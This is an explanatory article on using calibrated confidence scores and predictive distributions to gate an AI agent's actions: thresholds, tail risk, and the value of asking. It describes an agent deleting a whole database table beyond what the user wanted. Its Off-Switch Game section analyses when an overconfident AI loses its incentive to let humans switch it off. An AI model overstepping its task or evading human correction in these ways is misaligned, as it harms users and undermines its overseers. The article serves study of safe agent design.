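# Calibrated uncertainty for deciding when an AI agent should act: predictive distributions and confidence scores

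## What a gate decides and what a calibrated forecast is

An AI agent is a system that completes a task by taking actions through software tools, usually many in a row. It is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more text. Some of that text instructs other programs to do things such as search a mailbox, run a command or pay an invoice. Codex CLI, OpenAI's local software agent, changes code on the user's machine (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). Other agents book flights or handle customer accounts. Agents' actions have real consequences. Examples in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) include costly bookings, changes to databases and commands that nobody can undo.

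Before an agent's action runs, a person or a system has to decide whether it should. One approach is to forecast what the action will do and base the decision on that forecast. How well this works depends on the form of the forecast, which may be a single number or a probability for each possible outcome. It also depends on calibration, which means roughly that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

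### The agent's loop and the place of the gate

Agents work in a loop. In each step, as *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the model reasons about the current state, issues an action such as a block of code or a tool call, and receives an observation. The observation, which may be the tool's output, an error message or a reply from the user, joins the record of everything so far, and the model uses that record to write its next action. GitHub's documentation for Copilot CLI, its command-line tool, describes the program around the model as "purely mechanical": the program runs the tool the model requests and calls the model again, until the model produces a final response instead of another request. The whole sequence of actions and observations on one task is called a trajectory.

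Oh and colleagues also account for the state of the environment, which the agent can see only in part. A flight-booking agent can see its full conversation with the customer, but it learns what the airline's database contains only by querying it. The agent therefore has incomplete information when it proposes an action, so the action's effect is somewhat uncertain.

A gate is the rule or component that decides what happens to a proposed action. It sits between proposal and execution, a step the bare loop lacks. Suppose a user tells an office agent to send the quarterly figures to Sam. The address book lists two Sams, one in the finance department and one at a client firm. The agent drafts an email to Sam in finance and attaches the file. The gate can let the email go, have the agent ask the user which Sam is meant, or have it gather evidence, such as who received last quarter's figures. It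 can also defer the decision to another person or a stronger model, or refuse to send the email.

In *ReDAct* (2026), a small model proposes each action, and the agent estimates how uncertain the proposal is and defers uncertain ones to a larger, stronger model. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) describes a progression in how agents respond to their own uncertainty, from abstaining, to probing the source of the confusion, to asking well-chosen questions. All of these responses are useful in a gate, because even a good question does not help if the user does not know the answer, and an agent should drop some actions entirely.

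A gate has to compare what would happen under each of its options, including letting the action go ahead. A high predicted risk of failure is not enough reason to stop the agent because, as Li and colleagues explain, it does not by itself show whether stepping in would help. A task that is likely to fail may be impossible to rescue, and correcting one that was going well can introduce a new error. Some gates do not forecast and instead grant or withhold whole classes of irreversible operations in advance.

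### One number or a distribution

A confidence score is one number that accompanies an answer or an action, and people usually read it as the chance that the answer or action is correct. For the email to Sam, the agent might report 95%. The simplest gate compares the score with a threshold. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example, the Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent, which answers a question directly when its confidence is above a threshold and uses its tools otherwise.

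A predictive distribution gives a probability to each possible outcome of an action. Forecasters in other fields have used these distributions for decades. *Probabilistic Forecasting* (Gneiting and Katzfuss, 2014) defines a probabilistic forecast as a predictive distribution over future quantities or events. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) cites their use in weather forecasting, the Bank of England's inflation reports and financial risk management. For an agent, the distribution should also list how bad each outcome would be. The table below uses invented figures to show what this adds in the email case. In office A the address book gives full names and departments, so a mix-up is very unlikely, while in office B both entries just read "Sam".

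| What happens to the email | How bad it is | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam in finance receives it | This is what the user wanted | 95% | 95% |
| The mail service fails and nothing arrives | The agent sends it again later | 4.9% | 1% |
| Sam at the client firm receives it | Confidential figures leave the company for good | 0.1% | 4% |

The confidence score is 95% in both offices, so any threshold on it gives the same decision for both emails. But in office A the remaining 5% of outcomes are nearly all nuisances, while in office B one email in twenty-five ends in a leak. Most people would want the agent in office B to check first.

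A forecast can also cover a quantity that may take any value, such as the cost an agent incurs when it rents computing power to run an analysis. For such quantities, Gneiting and colleagues use a curve that gives, for every value, the probability that the result is at or below it. A gate could use the curve to find the chance that the bill exceeds the user's budget, which a confidence score for "the analysis will run correctly" doesn't provide.

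The predictive distribution that a gate needs covers the consequences of an action. A language model's own probabilities cover the different things it might write next. A wide spread in those probabilities doesn't necessarily signal risk because, as Oh and colleagues point out, many steps have several valid actions. If an agent is emailing a file, there may be a dozen good ways to word the message, and uncertainty among them has little to do with who will receive the file.

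If an action has only two possible outcomes, a single confidence score gives the whole distribution, because the probability of one outcome fixes the probability of the other. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* notes this for yes-or-no events. For example, if every failed upload is equally harmful, a 98% chance of success fully describes the possible outcomes of uploading a file. In the email example, the probability of "correct" doesn't give the whole distribution, because "incorrect" covers both a delay and a leak.

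### Calibration

A gate can rely on a probability only if it matches what tends to happen. The standard illustration comes from the weather. Take all the days for which a forecaster announced a 70% chance of rain: over a long run, it should rain on about 70% of them. Calibration is this agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The ICLR Blogposts article writes it as

$$P(\text{event} \mid \pi) = \pi$$

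where $\pi$ is the probability that the forecaster states. In words, among all the cases with a stated probability of $\pi$, the event happens in a fraction $\pi$ of them. A calibrated predictive distribution meets the same condition for every outcome on its list. If the agent in office B gives many emails the distribution in the table, then about four in every hundred of those emails should reach the wrong Sam and about one should fail to arrive.

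Real forecasts can be well calibrated in one part of the probability range and poorly calibrated in another. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim compared the channel's forecasts with recorded precipitation at 42 places in the United States over 14 months. Near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but when the channel gave a 20% chance for the same day, precipitation followed only 5.5% of the time. Bickel and Kim attribute this to adjustments by the channel's human forecasters, which biased the low probabilities, perhaps because of the software they used. The error hardly matters for deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but it would matter a good deal for a gate, because the probabilities of rare and severe outcomes lie at the low end of the range. A single contrary event is enough to break the calibration of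 forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%, which Bickel and Kim consider a good reason to avoid them.

Next week's weather is harder to predict than this afternoon's, but calibration should not get worse as forecasts reach further ahead, since a 30% chance ought to mean 30% at any range. A forecaster who knows little about next week can still be calibrated by staying close to the long-run average. This is relevant to agents with long tasks.

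Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Precipitation fell in about 21% of the periods that Bickel and Kim examined, so someone who announced a 21% chance every day would have been close to calibrated overall but would not have helped anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Such a forecaster lacks discrimination, which is how well a forecast separates the cases that go wrong from those that go right. An agent that reports 95% for every email it drafts may also be calibrated, but its gate cannot use that score to choose which emails to hold back. Gneiting and colleagues recommend that forecasters concentrate their distributions as much as they can while keeping them calibrated.

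Calibration is also defined relative to a particular event. For an agent, that event could concern a single step, such as whether an email reaches the right person, or the whole trajectory, such as whether the user ends up with what they asked for. Lin and colleagues define calibration separately for the two, and a number calibrated for one need not be calibrated for the other.

### Uncertainty that a question can remove

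Two actions may be equally likely to go wrong for different reasons, and the reason affects which option the gate should choose. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, set out the traditional division between reducible and irreducible uncertainty. Reducible (epistemic) uncertainty comes from something the model does not know but could find out. Irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty comes from inherently unclear or noisy data, so some risk of error remains however good the model is.

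In the email example, the uncertainty about which Sam the user means is reducible, because one short question settles it. If the mail service, which an outside company runs, loses one message in twenty at random, the uncertainty about whether this message will be lost is irreducible, because neither asking the user nor searching old emails can resolve it. The agent may notice the failure afterwards and resend the message, but that doesn't make the failure more predictable. When an email has a 5% chance of going wrong, a question that takes a few seconds removes the risk if all of it comes from the two Sams, but only annoys the user if all of it comes from the mail service.

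Researchers apply these labels differently. Lin and colleagues list an underspecified instruction under aleatoric uncertainty, even though their remedy is to request clarification. This makes some sense, because further training would not teach the model which Sam this user means today. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the traditional division breaks down once a system can hold a conversation. In their example, a user asks when the first Harry Potter movie came out. The answer depends on the country, which the model doesn't know but can ask about. They draw on Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who wrote about models in engineering and held that uncertainty counts as reducible until one decides to stop asking. On that view, the labels show which uncertainties someone intends to reduce.

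This relative sense is the practical one for a gate. Uncertainty is reducible if the agent can take some step to remove it before acting. The same doubt about Sam is reducible at eleven in the morning but irreducible for an agent that has to finish a job overnight, while everyone who knows the answer is asleep. Asking also doesn't help if the user lacks the missing information, as Kirchhof and colleagues mention. Lin and colleagues observe that an agent can sometimes also reduce the noise in what a tool returns, by repeating a query to an unreliable service or checking one search result against another source.

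A predictive distribution does not sort its probabilities into these kinds. The 4% in the table is the current chance of a leak. To work out the value of asking the user a question, the gate would also need a forecast of how the answer would change that 4%.

A distribution is harder to estimate and check than a confidence score. A score requires only one probability per action, which a developer can check against a log of which actions turned out right. A distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome, and the outcomes that matter most are often the rarest. If one email in a thousand causes a leak, a log of a thousand emails may well contain no leaks. The case for using a distribution therefore depends on when its extra information changes what the agent should do, and on whether anyone can obtain that information in a trustworthy form.

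## When one confidence number is enough and when it is not

A calibrated confidence score is enough for some decisions. The simplest is whether to act when the action can only turn out right or wrong. How bad it is to act wrongly, compared with holding back when acting would have been right, determines a threshold, and the action goes ahead if the score reaches it.

### The threshold for two outcomes

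Let $p$ be the probability that acting is right. Acting when it is wrong costs $c_{FP}$ (a false positive), and holding back when acting would have been right costs $c_{FN}$ (a false negative). Acting goes wrong with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$. Holding back is a mistake with probability $p$, so its expected cost is $p\,c_{FN}$. Acting is at least as good as holding back when the first of these amounts is no larger than the second, which rearranges to

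$$p \ge \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) uses this threshold to test whether language models' actions match their stated probabilities. In the paper's examples, the threshold is 10/11, or 0.909, when acting wrongly is ten times as bad as wrongly holding back. It is 0.5 when the two mistakes are equally bad, and 0.091 when wrongly holding back is ten times as bad. In one case, a student has failed every course so far, and the decision is whether to offer academic support. The paper assigns a loss of 100 to unnecessary support and 1,000 to a missed dropout, so support is worth offering once the chance of dropping out reaches 9.1%, well before the student is more likely than not to leave.

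The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. A developer who sets a gate at 90% without considering costs has therefore implicitly chosen a ratio of nine to one. Setting the threshold still requires both costs. In some of their test cases, Yamin and colleagues replace one cost with an irrelevant sentence. The threshold then can't be determined, and the correct response is to report the probability, name the missing cost and make no decision.

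The rule also covers actions that bring benefits, if each loss is measured as the shortfall from the best result available in that situation. Suppose a correct action is worth 50, a wrong one loses 200 and holding back is worth 0. Holding back when the action would have worked forgoes 50, and acting when it fails loses 200, so the threshold is 200/(200 + 50), or 80%.

### Chow's rule

This reasoning is much older than AI agents. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for deciding when a pattern recognition system should decline to classify an unclear input. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, restated the rule as rejecting any input whose most likely class has a probability below a threshold, which depends on how harmful an error is compared with a rejection.

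In the modern version, set out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020), a correct answer has a loss of 0, a wrong one has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of $c$, which is below 0.5. The system should answer only when the probability it assigns to its most likely answer exceeds $1-c$. For example, a machine that reads handwritten digits might be able to pass a smudged one to a clerk. If the clerk's time costs a fifth as much as a misreading, then $c$ is 0.2 and the machine should read the digit itself only when that probability is above 80%.

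The formula gives the same threshold as before. Rejecting a digit that the machine would have read correctly adds a loss of 0.2. Accepting a wrong reading gives a loss of 1, which is 0.8 more than the loss from rejecting the digit. The threshold is therefore 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8.

A single confidence number can be enough even when an action has many possible outcomes, as long as all the ways of being wrong are equally bad. For example, when a system reads a smudged digit, Chow's rule uses only the probability of the most likely digit. How the remaining probability is divided among the other nine doesn't affect the decision, because the rule treats every misreading as equally bad.

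*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) considers people who lose nothing for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer and a fixed amount for "I don't know". It proves that they can safely act on a forecast, and predict their average losses from it, if and only if the probability of its top answer is calibrated. For people with arbitrary losses, the same guarantee requires the entire distribution to be calibrated. Zhao and colleagues regard right-or-wrong decisions with an option to abstain as a tiny subset of the decisions that matter in practice.

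For decisions in that subset, a distribution would add nothing to a calibrated score, though the score may still be poor. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) explains that calibration guarantees the best decisions only among those that rely on the forecast alone. If the score discriminates poorly between right and wrong, dividing "wrong" into finer categories would not help.

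### The same confidence and opposite decisions

The threshold rule breaks down when some failures are much worse than others. Suppose an agent looks after a company's database and proposes to delete duplicate records from two tables. One table holds old system logs, which are backed up in full elsewhere. In this example, with invented figures, the log clean-up has a 95% chance of success, and success is worth 50 to the company. In the other 5% of cases, the agent deletes the wrong rows and an employee has to restore them, which costs 200.

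The other table holds customer records. The customer clean-up also has a 95% chance of success, worth 50. It has a 4.5% chance of the same recoverable error and a 0.5% chance of destroying records that exist nowhere else, which would cost the company 100,000. Leaving the duplicates alone is worth 0 in both tables. The expected values of acting are

$$\text{Log clean-up: } 0.95 \times 50 - 0.05 \times 200 = +37.5$$

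$$\text{Customer clean-up: } 0.95 \times 50 - 0.045 \times 200 - 0.005 \times 100{,}000 = -461.5$$

The agent should clean up the logs and leave the customer records alone, but both actions score 95%, so no threshold on the score can separate them, as with the emails from the two offices. Recalibration cannot separate them either. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Calibration Is Not Control* that a strictly increasing adjustment to a score keeps every case in the same order, so equal scores remain equal.

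The score gives the right decisions if each clean-up has its own threshold. The threshold is 80% for the logs, as worked out above, and about 99.5% for the customer records, where the average failure costs 10,180. But that average depends on how failures divide between recoverable errors and permanent losses, so the gate would need that part of the distribution to set the threshold.

The company needs a quite precise estimate of how the chance of failure splits between permanent loss and other failures. If the total chance of failure stays at 5%, the customer clean-up breaks even when the chance of permanent loss is about one in 2,700. The company should go ahead if that chance is one in 10,000 and hold back if it is one in 1,000, but the confidence score is 95% in both cases.

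Deletions like this are a recognised way for agents to fail. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites a catalogue of failures compiled by Microsoft's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them. In one example, an agent deletes an entire database table when the user wanted to "get rid of" one record. The paper also cites a finding that automatic graders for web tasks give a zero both to an agent that abstains and to an agent that leaks a user's credit card. A confidence score trained on grades like these would learn to predict zeros, but it could not learn that some zeros reflect far more harm than others.

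### Limits on the worst outcomes

When decisions are based on expected value, many small gains can outweigh a rare disaster, and some users will not accept that. Suppose better safeguards cut the chance of permanent loss in the customer clean-up to 0.03%, with recoverable errors making up the rest of the 5%. The expected value rises to about +7.6, so a company that cares only about averages should go ahead, but one that could not survive losing its customer records might still refuse.

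That company could limit the chance of a large loss, for example by barring any action with more than a one in 10,000 chance of costing over 10,000. This would rule out the clean-up with better safeguards, which has a three in 10,000 chance. To apply such a limit, a gate needs the probability that an action's loss will exceed a given amount.

Two other measures of tail risk come from finance. Value-at-risk, as Simeone defines it, is the largest payoff that an action reaches or exceeds with at least a chosen probability, such as 99%. Conditional value-at-risk is the average payoff over the remaining cases, here the worst 1%. The table applies both measures to the original clean-ups.

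| Measure | Log clean-up | Customer clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 95% | 95% |
| Expected value | +37.5 | -461.5 |
| Value-at-risk at 1% | -200 | -200 |
| Conditional value-at-risk at 1% | -200 | -50,100 |
| Chance of losing more than 10,000 | 0% | 0.5% |

Value-at-risk is the same for both clean-ups, even though people use it to be cautious. The customer clean-up does no worse than -200 in 99.5% of cases, which meets the 99% requirement, and the other 0.5% do not affect the measure. Simeone explains that value-at-risk limits how often failure occurs but does not measure how severe it is. A stricter level of 0.1% would reveal the permanent loss, but choosing that level requires knowing roughly how rare the loss is. Conditional value-at-risk distinguishes the two clean-ups because half of the worst 1% of cases for the customer table are permanent losses.

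Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk require different amounts of information about the predictive distribution. Simeone proves that an agent maximising value-at-risk doesn't need the distribution itself. It can use a prediction set, which is a set of outcomes that contains the true one at a chosen rate, and pick the action whose worst result within the set is best. This works as well as using the full distribution only if the set is chosen with the payoffs in mind. Conditional value-at-risk requires more, because it depends on the sizes and probabilities of the losses in the tail.

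### Forecasts that average two real possibilities

Another common way to reduce a forecast to one number is to take its mean. Suppose an agent has to book an engineer to receive a delivery that is equally likely to come on Monday or Friday. The mean arrival day is Wednesday, so an agent that plans around the mean will book the engineer for a day when the delivery won't come.

The trouble comes from the order of two operations. If $Z$ is the uncertain outcome and $C$ is the cost it leads to, then in general

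$$C(\mathbb{E}[Z]) \ne \mathbb{E}[C(Z)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the forecast. The left side is the cost of the average outcome, and the right side is the average cost of the possible outcomes. A planner should minimise the right side.

Huang (2026), in *MDN-VJEPA*, measured the difference with a world model, a learned model that predicts the results of an action. In the simulation, a robot must get past an obstacle. The same action from the same position may take it above or below the obstacle, depending on something the model cannot observe. The model's forecast is a mixture of several possible paths, each with a probability and a spread around it.

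Huang then used a single trained model to plan in two ways. When the planner evaluated each action by the mean path, the robot reached its goal in 44% of runs and hit the obstacle in 56%. In one illustrated example, the mean path seemed to clear the obstacle, but one of the two real routes ran into it. When the planner averaged the cost over the full mixture, the robot succeeded 99.75% of the time. Because the model was the same, all of the improvement came from how the planner used its predictions. A third version, which minimised the average cost of the worst outcomes, did slightly better, with collisions in 0.16% of runs.

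The experiment's other forecasts show that predicting separate routes and predicting the spread around them both mattered. A model that predicted separate routes with no spread led to collisions in 6% of runs. One that predicted a single broad bell curve never caused a collision, but its robot took paths about 25% longer, because the curve put probability in the gap between the real routes and the planner kept well away from the whole area. In a simpler prediction task, Huang varied the distance between the two possible futures. When they nearly overlapped, a single bell curve was as accurate as the mixture or slightly better.

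Huang built this world with two distinct routes, so the inequality applies to any action whose loss is not a linear function of its outcome, but the size of the gap does not carry over to agents that send emails or edit databases. The successful planner also reduced its forecast to one number per action, the expected loss. It calculated the loss for each possible outcome and then averaged the losses, whereas the planner that crashed averaged the outcomes first.

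### The case for forecasting the right number

A yes-or-no gate always ends by comparing one number with another, which raises a serious objection to predictive distributions. In the customer clean-up, the number was an expected value of -461.5. For a company with a strict limit, it would be the chance of a large loss. If the gate uses only that number, a developer could train a model to forecast it directly and skip the distribution.

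Charoenphakdee and colleagues defend this approach for decisions that follow Chow's rule. They cite the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's argument that, when information is limited, one should not solve a more general problem as a step towards the one that matters. If the threshold is 80%, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 88% or 96%, so effort spent telling them apart is wasted. The researchers therefore train classifiers to determine only which side of the threshold a case is on, and they prove that ideal classifiers of this sort reproduce Chow's rule exactly.

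According to Zhao and colleagues, calibrating a full distribution may also require an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. The growth is polynomial if the forecast needs to support only decisions among a limited number of actions. Most gates have only a handful of options, so calibrating every detail of the distribution may be unnecessary.

The best experimental evidence for the objection comes from Zhang and colleagues. They worked mainly in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores by issuing text commands. At a given point in a task, their controller could let the agent continue, hand over to an expert or quit. The researchers replayed tasks to the same point and carried out each option, so they knew the outcome of each. They then trained predictors of the same type on the same 26 features, changing only what each one predicted.

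When the predictor gave a single number for the risk that the agent would fail, decisions based on it had a regret of 0.513, meaning the average payoff lost compared with the option that turned out best. Regret fell to 0.094 when the single number was instead a forecast of the payoff from handing over. The failure score did badly because the best response varied among high-risk situations. Above a score of 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%. Recalibrating a related confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not change its regret.

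A controller trained on the results of the different options also did well with a real handoff to a stronger model, GPT-5.4. On 300 new tasks, it handed over 35% of the time and succeeded on 45% of the tasks, while a controller that used the failure score handed over 48% of the time and succeeded on 37%. The gains were much smaller on two sets of reasoning questions, where the intervention was to have the same model check its own answer. The agents were also fairly small language models. Still, the experiment shows that replacing a poorly chosen number with a well-chosen one can recover most of the lost performance without a distribution over outcomes.

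The claim that a direct forecast needs less data is weaker when the loss is rare. With the probabilities given earlier, a log of 100 customer clean-ups has about a 60% chance of containing no permanent loss, in which case the average recorded payoff will be around +39 per clean-up. A model trained on such a log to predict the expected value would recommend an action whose true expected value is -461.5. A distribution learned from the same log would be just as wrong. But if a developer forecasts the outcomes separately, the inputs can come from different sources. Logs from many tables can show how often the agent deletes the wrong rows, a query can establish whether a copy exists, and the company can state what losing the records would cost.

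### When the costs change

The main reply to the objection is that an expected value holds for only one set of costs. Suppose a second company uses the same agent. Its website runs on the database, so a recoverable error takes the site offline and costs 500. It needs little of the data in its customer table, so a permanent loss costs only 1,000. The table below adds a clean-up of invoices, with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a recoverable error. Success is worth 50 to both companies.

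| Clean-up | Recoverable error | Permanent loss | Value to first company | Value to second company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | 5% | 0% | +37.5 (act) | +22.5 (act) |
| Customers | 4.5% | 0.5% | -461.5 (hold back) | +20 (act) |
| Invoices | 10% | 0% | +25 (act) | -5 (hold back) |

For the second company, the right decisions for the customer and invoice tables are reversed. No threshold on the first company's expected values would work for the second, because the invoice clean-up has the higher expected value of the two but is the one the second company should stop. A model trained to predict the first company's payoffs would have to be retrained, while a gate that had kept the probabilities could calculate the new values with a few multiplications.

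When there are only two possible outcomes, a confidence score is still usable if the losses from wrong decisions change, because only the threshold for acting has to move. An expected loss is harder to reuse than a probability because it is calculated from a particular set of losses.

In *Omnipredictors*, Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) argue for keeping predictions separate from losses, because developers may not know the losses when they train a model, and several decisions may rely on the same prediction. For example, a forecast of whether a person has an infectious disease could inform a decision about going for a walk or about going to work in a nursing home. They also show that a prediction tailored to one measure of loss can discard information that another requires. If a quantity is 0 with probability 0.4 and otherwise lies evenly between 0.8 and 1, the best single guess is the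 mean, 0.54, for squared error (the paper prints 0.45) and the median, about 0.83, for absolute error, and neither guess can be worked out from the other.

People can adapt some predictors to many different costs after training. This idea also bears on how to check forecasts for users whose costs are unknown. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) describes the advantage for yes-or-no outcomes, where a decision-maker can train one model and choose the loss later. For outcomes that take many values, *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024) looks for descriptions that are shorter than the full distribution but still support a family of losses.

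But a general-purpose distribution is not equally good for everyone. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, compared a conventional weather model with a machine-learning one on decisions about protecting crops from frost. The models' temperature forecasts 15 days ahead were about equally good by standard measures, but choosing the machine-learning model would have cut costs by up to 15% for growers of hardy crops and raised them by up to 11% for growers of frost-sensitive ones. These percentages are illustrative, because Raeth and Ludwig made up the cost functions to represent plausible growers. They suggest that developers could fine-tune a forecasting model on the costs of a specific decision, which supports the objection wherever those costs are known.

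The available options can change as well as the costs. When Zhang and colleagues limited their expert to two or three steps, the single-number forecasts no longer did better than the failure score. Only a pair of forecasts, one for continuing and one for handing over, still did. At the other extreme, if an intervention always succeeds, the controller needs only the chance of failure.

Forecasting one number directly works better when an organisation repeats the same kind of decision, knows its costs, chooses from a stable set of options and has recorded enough serious failures to learn from. A predictive distribution is worth the extra work when an agent serves users with different stakes, when users set their own limits on severe losses, or when the chance of a disaster and its cost must be estimated from different evidence.

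The distribution often has to cover only a few outcomes. For the database agent, two probabilities are enough, one for a recoverable error and one for a permanent loss. A gate can use them to calculate the expected value for either company and to check whether the chance of permanent loss is within a set limit. If the harm depends on how many records the agent destroys, the gate also needs a forecast of that number.

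## Choosing between acting, asking and checking

In the database clean-ups, the agent could only go ahead or leave the duplicates alone. Often an agent can also find out more before deciding, by asking the user, running a test or consulting a stronger model. Each takes time, money or someone's attention, so the gate has to estimate how much the answer would improve the decision. Decision analysts call this improvement the value of information, which Lin and colleagues trace to work by Howard in 1966.

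### What a perfect answer is worth

Let $U$ be the worth of an action compared with doing nothing, which is worth 0. The gate has a predictive distribution for $U$ but does not know its value. Without asking, the best it can do is act if the mean of $U$ is positive and hold back otherwise, which is worth $\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$. If an answer would reveal $U$ exactly, the agent could act only when $U$ is positive. That is worth $\max(U,0)$ in each case and $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$ on average. The value of asking is the difference:

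$$V = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

The agent should ask if $V$ is greater than the cost of asking.

Suppose an agent looks after a company's rented servers and proposes two actions, again with invented figures. Deleting some temporary files is certain to save 10. Shutting down a server that looks idle is a gamble. There is a 50% chance that nobody uses it, in which case the company gains 110, and a 50% chance that a colleague depends on it, in which case the company loses 90. Both actions have a mean worth of +10, but the value of asking differs:

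$$\text{Temporary files: } 10 - 10 = 0$$

$$\text{Idle server: } (0.5 \times 110 + 0.5 \times 0) - 10 = 45$$

If interrupting a colleague reduces the payoff by 20, the agent should delete the files without asking but ask before shutting down the server. For the server, asking first gives an average payoff of 35 after that reduction, compared with 10 for shutting it down straight away.

An answer has value only if it might change the agent's decision, even when the possible outcomes vary widely. If the shutdown were worth either +10 or +210, the spread would be just as wide, but asking would be worth 0 because the agent would go ahead whatever the answer.

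When the agent would otherwise act, $V$ is the average loss that the answer would prevent. When it would otherwise hold back, $V$ is the average gain that the answer would allow. In the first company's database, $V$ differs between two clean-ups with the same 95% confidence score. Suppose a trial run on a copy of the table would reveal exactly what a clean-up will do. For the logs, the agent would act anyway, so the trial run would prevent an average loss of 0.05 × 200, or 10. For the customer records, the agent would hold back, so the trial run would allow an average gain of 0.95 × 50, or 47.5. If a trial run costs 20, the agent should skip it for the logs and do it for the customer records. After subtracting the cost of the trial run, the customer clean-up is worth 27.5 on average.

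### Reviewers who miss things

Real reviewers make mistakes. Suppose the agent refers the server shutdown to a person who stops a share $r$ of the harmful shutdowns and never stops a harmless one. The average result is

$$0.5 \times 110 - 0.5 \times (1-r) \times 90 = 10 + 45r$$

The review therefore adds $45r$. At a cost of 20, it pays only if $r$ is above 20/45, or about 0.44.

A reviewer who also blocks a share $s$ of the harmless shutdowns loses $55s$, so the gain falls to $45r - 55s$. A reviewer who catches 60% of the harmful shutdowns and blocks 15% of the harmless ones adds 18.75, which is slightly too little to justify the review. Developers have to measure both rates, because the rates depend on how people review in practice.

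The reviewer has to be more reliable to be worth asking when the agent would otherwise have held back. If the stakes are reversed, so that the shutdown gains 90 or loses 110, the mean is -10 and an agent that can't ask should leave the server running. A perfect answer is still worth 45, but an imperfect reviewer now approves some harmful shutdowns that wouldn't have happened without the review. If the reviewer catches a share $r$ of the harmful shutdowns, the average result is $-10 + 55r$, so $r$ must exceed about 0.55 to make up for the 20 lost by asking. A reviewer who catches half of them is therefore worth consulting under the original stakes but not under the reversed ones.

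### Three options and two thresholds

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied expected utility to this kind of choice long before language-model agents existed. LookOut, a program developed at Microsoft Research, helped people schedule meetings from their email. It estimated the probability $p$ that the user wanted this help with a given message. It could then do nothing, open a dialogue to ask, or go ahead. Each option has one utility if the user has the goal and another if not, so its expected utility is

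$$p\,u(\text{option, goal}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{option, no goal})$$

The average value of each option is a straight line when plotted against $p$, and the agent should choose the option with the highest line. The lines cross at two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and another between asking and acting. For the server with the original stakes, let $p$ be the probability that nobody uses it. Shutting it down is worth $110p - 90(1-p)$ on average, and asking first is worth $110p - 20$. The agent should leave the server alone if $p$ is below 18%, ask if it is between 18% and 78%, and shut it down if it is higher. Without the option to ask, the only threshold would be 45%. The range for asking shrinks as the penalty for asking rises, and it disappears when the penalty reaches 49.5.

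Horvitz also considered timing. LookOut used the length of a message to estimate how long the user would want to spend on it before the program stepped in.

LookOut is a good example of using a single calibrated probability to choose among three options. The program's uncertainty was about the user's goal, which the user knows, so it could treat asking as sure to resolve it. A gate can treat some of its questions the same way, such as which Sam the user meant.

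### The Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) uses the same calculation to study whether a machine would let people switch it off. A robot can act without human oversight, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, which gives a human the chance to switch it off. The robot is uncertain about $U$, the value of the action to the human. If the human knows $U$ and decides rationally, they will allow the action only when $U$ is positive. Waiting is then worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$, and the robot's incentive to wait is exactly $V$. With the server's figures, the robot gains 45 by waiting, but it would gain nothing if it were already certain of $U$.

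The argument works only if the human is at least somewhat rational. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring then adds $45 - 100e$ in the server example, which is positive if the human is wrong less than 45% of the time. For the temporary files, which are certain to save 10, any chance of a mistake makes deferring worse than acting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) draws the same conclusion about a robot that is too certain of what the human wants and knows that the human is irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the human's rationality is limited, the robot will leave its off-switch working only if it is uncertain. Overconfidence therefore makes a bad action look good to an agent and also removes its reason to ask about it.

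In the game, the robot defers because it is uncertain about what the human wants, and the human can resolve that uncertainty. The argument doesn't give the robot a reason to defer about things the human can't know either.

### When no answer can help

Most answers reveal only part of what the agent would like to know, and some reveal nothing. If $S$ stands for the answer, the value of asking is

$$V_S = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(\mathbb{E}[U \mid S],0)\big] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

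where $\mathbb{E}[U \mid S]$ is the mean worth of the action once the agent has heard the answer. If the answer has no connection with the outcome, this mean stays the same whatever the answer is. The two terms are then equal, and asking is worth 0.

Suppose the server is a spare that matters only if a random surge of traffic arrives tonight, which has a 50% chance. The company again gains 110 or loses 90, but no colleague can know which. Asking would cost 20 and change nothing, so an agent that goes by expected value should shut the server down without asking, for an expected gain of 10. If the possible results were +1,010 and -990, perfect foresight would be worth 495, but a colleague's answer would still be worth 0. A company that limits large losses might forbid this gamble, but it would still have no reason to ask first.

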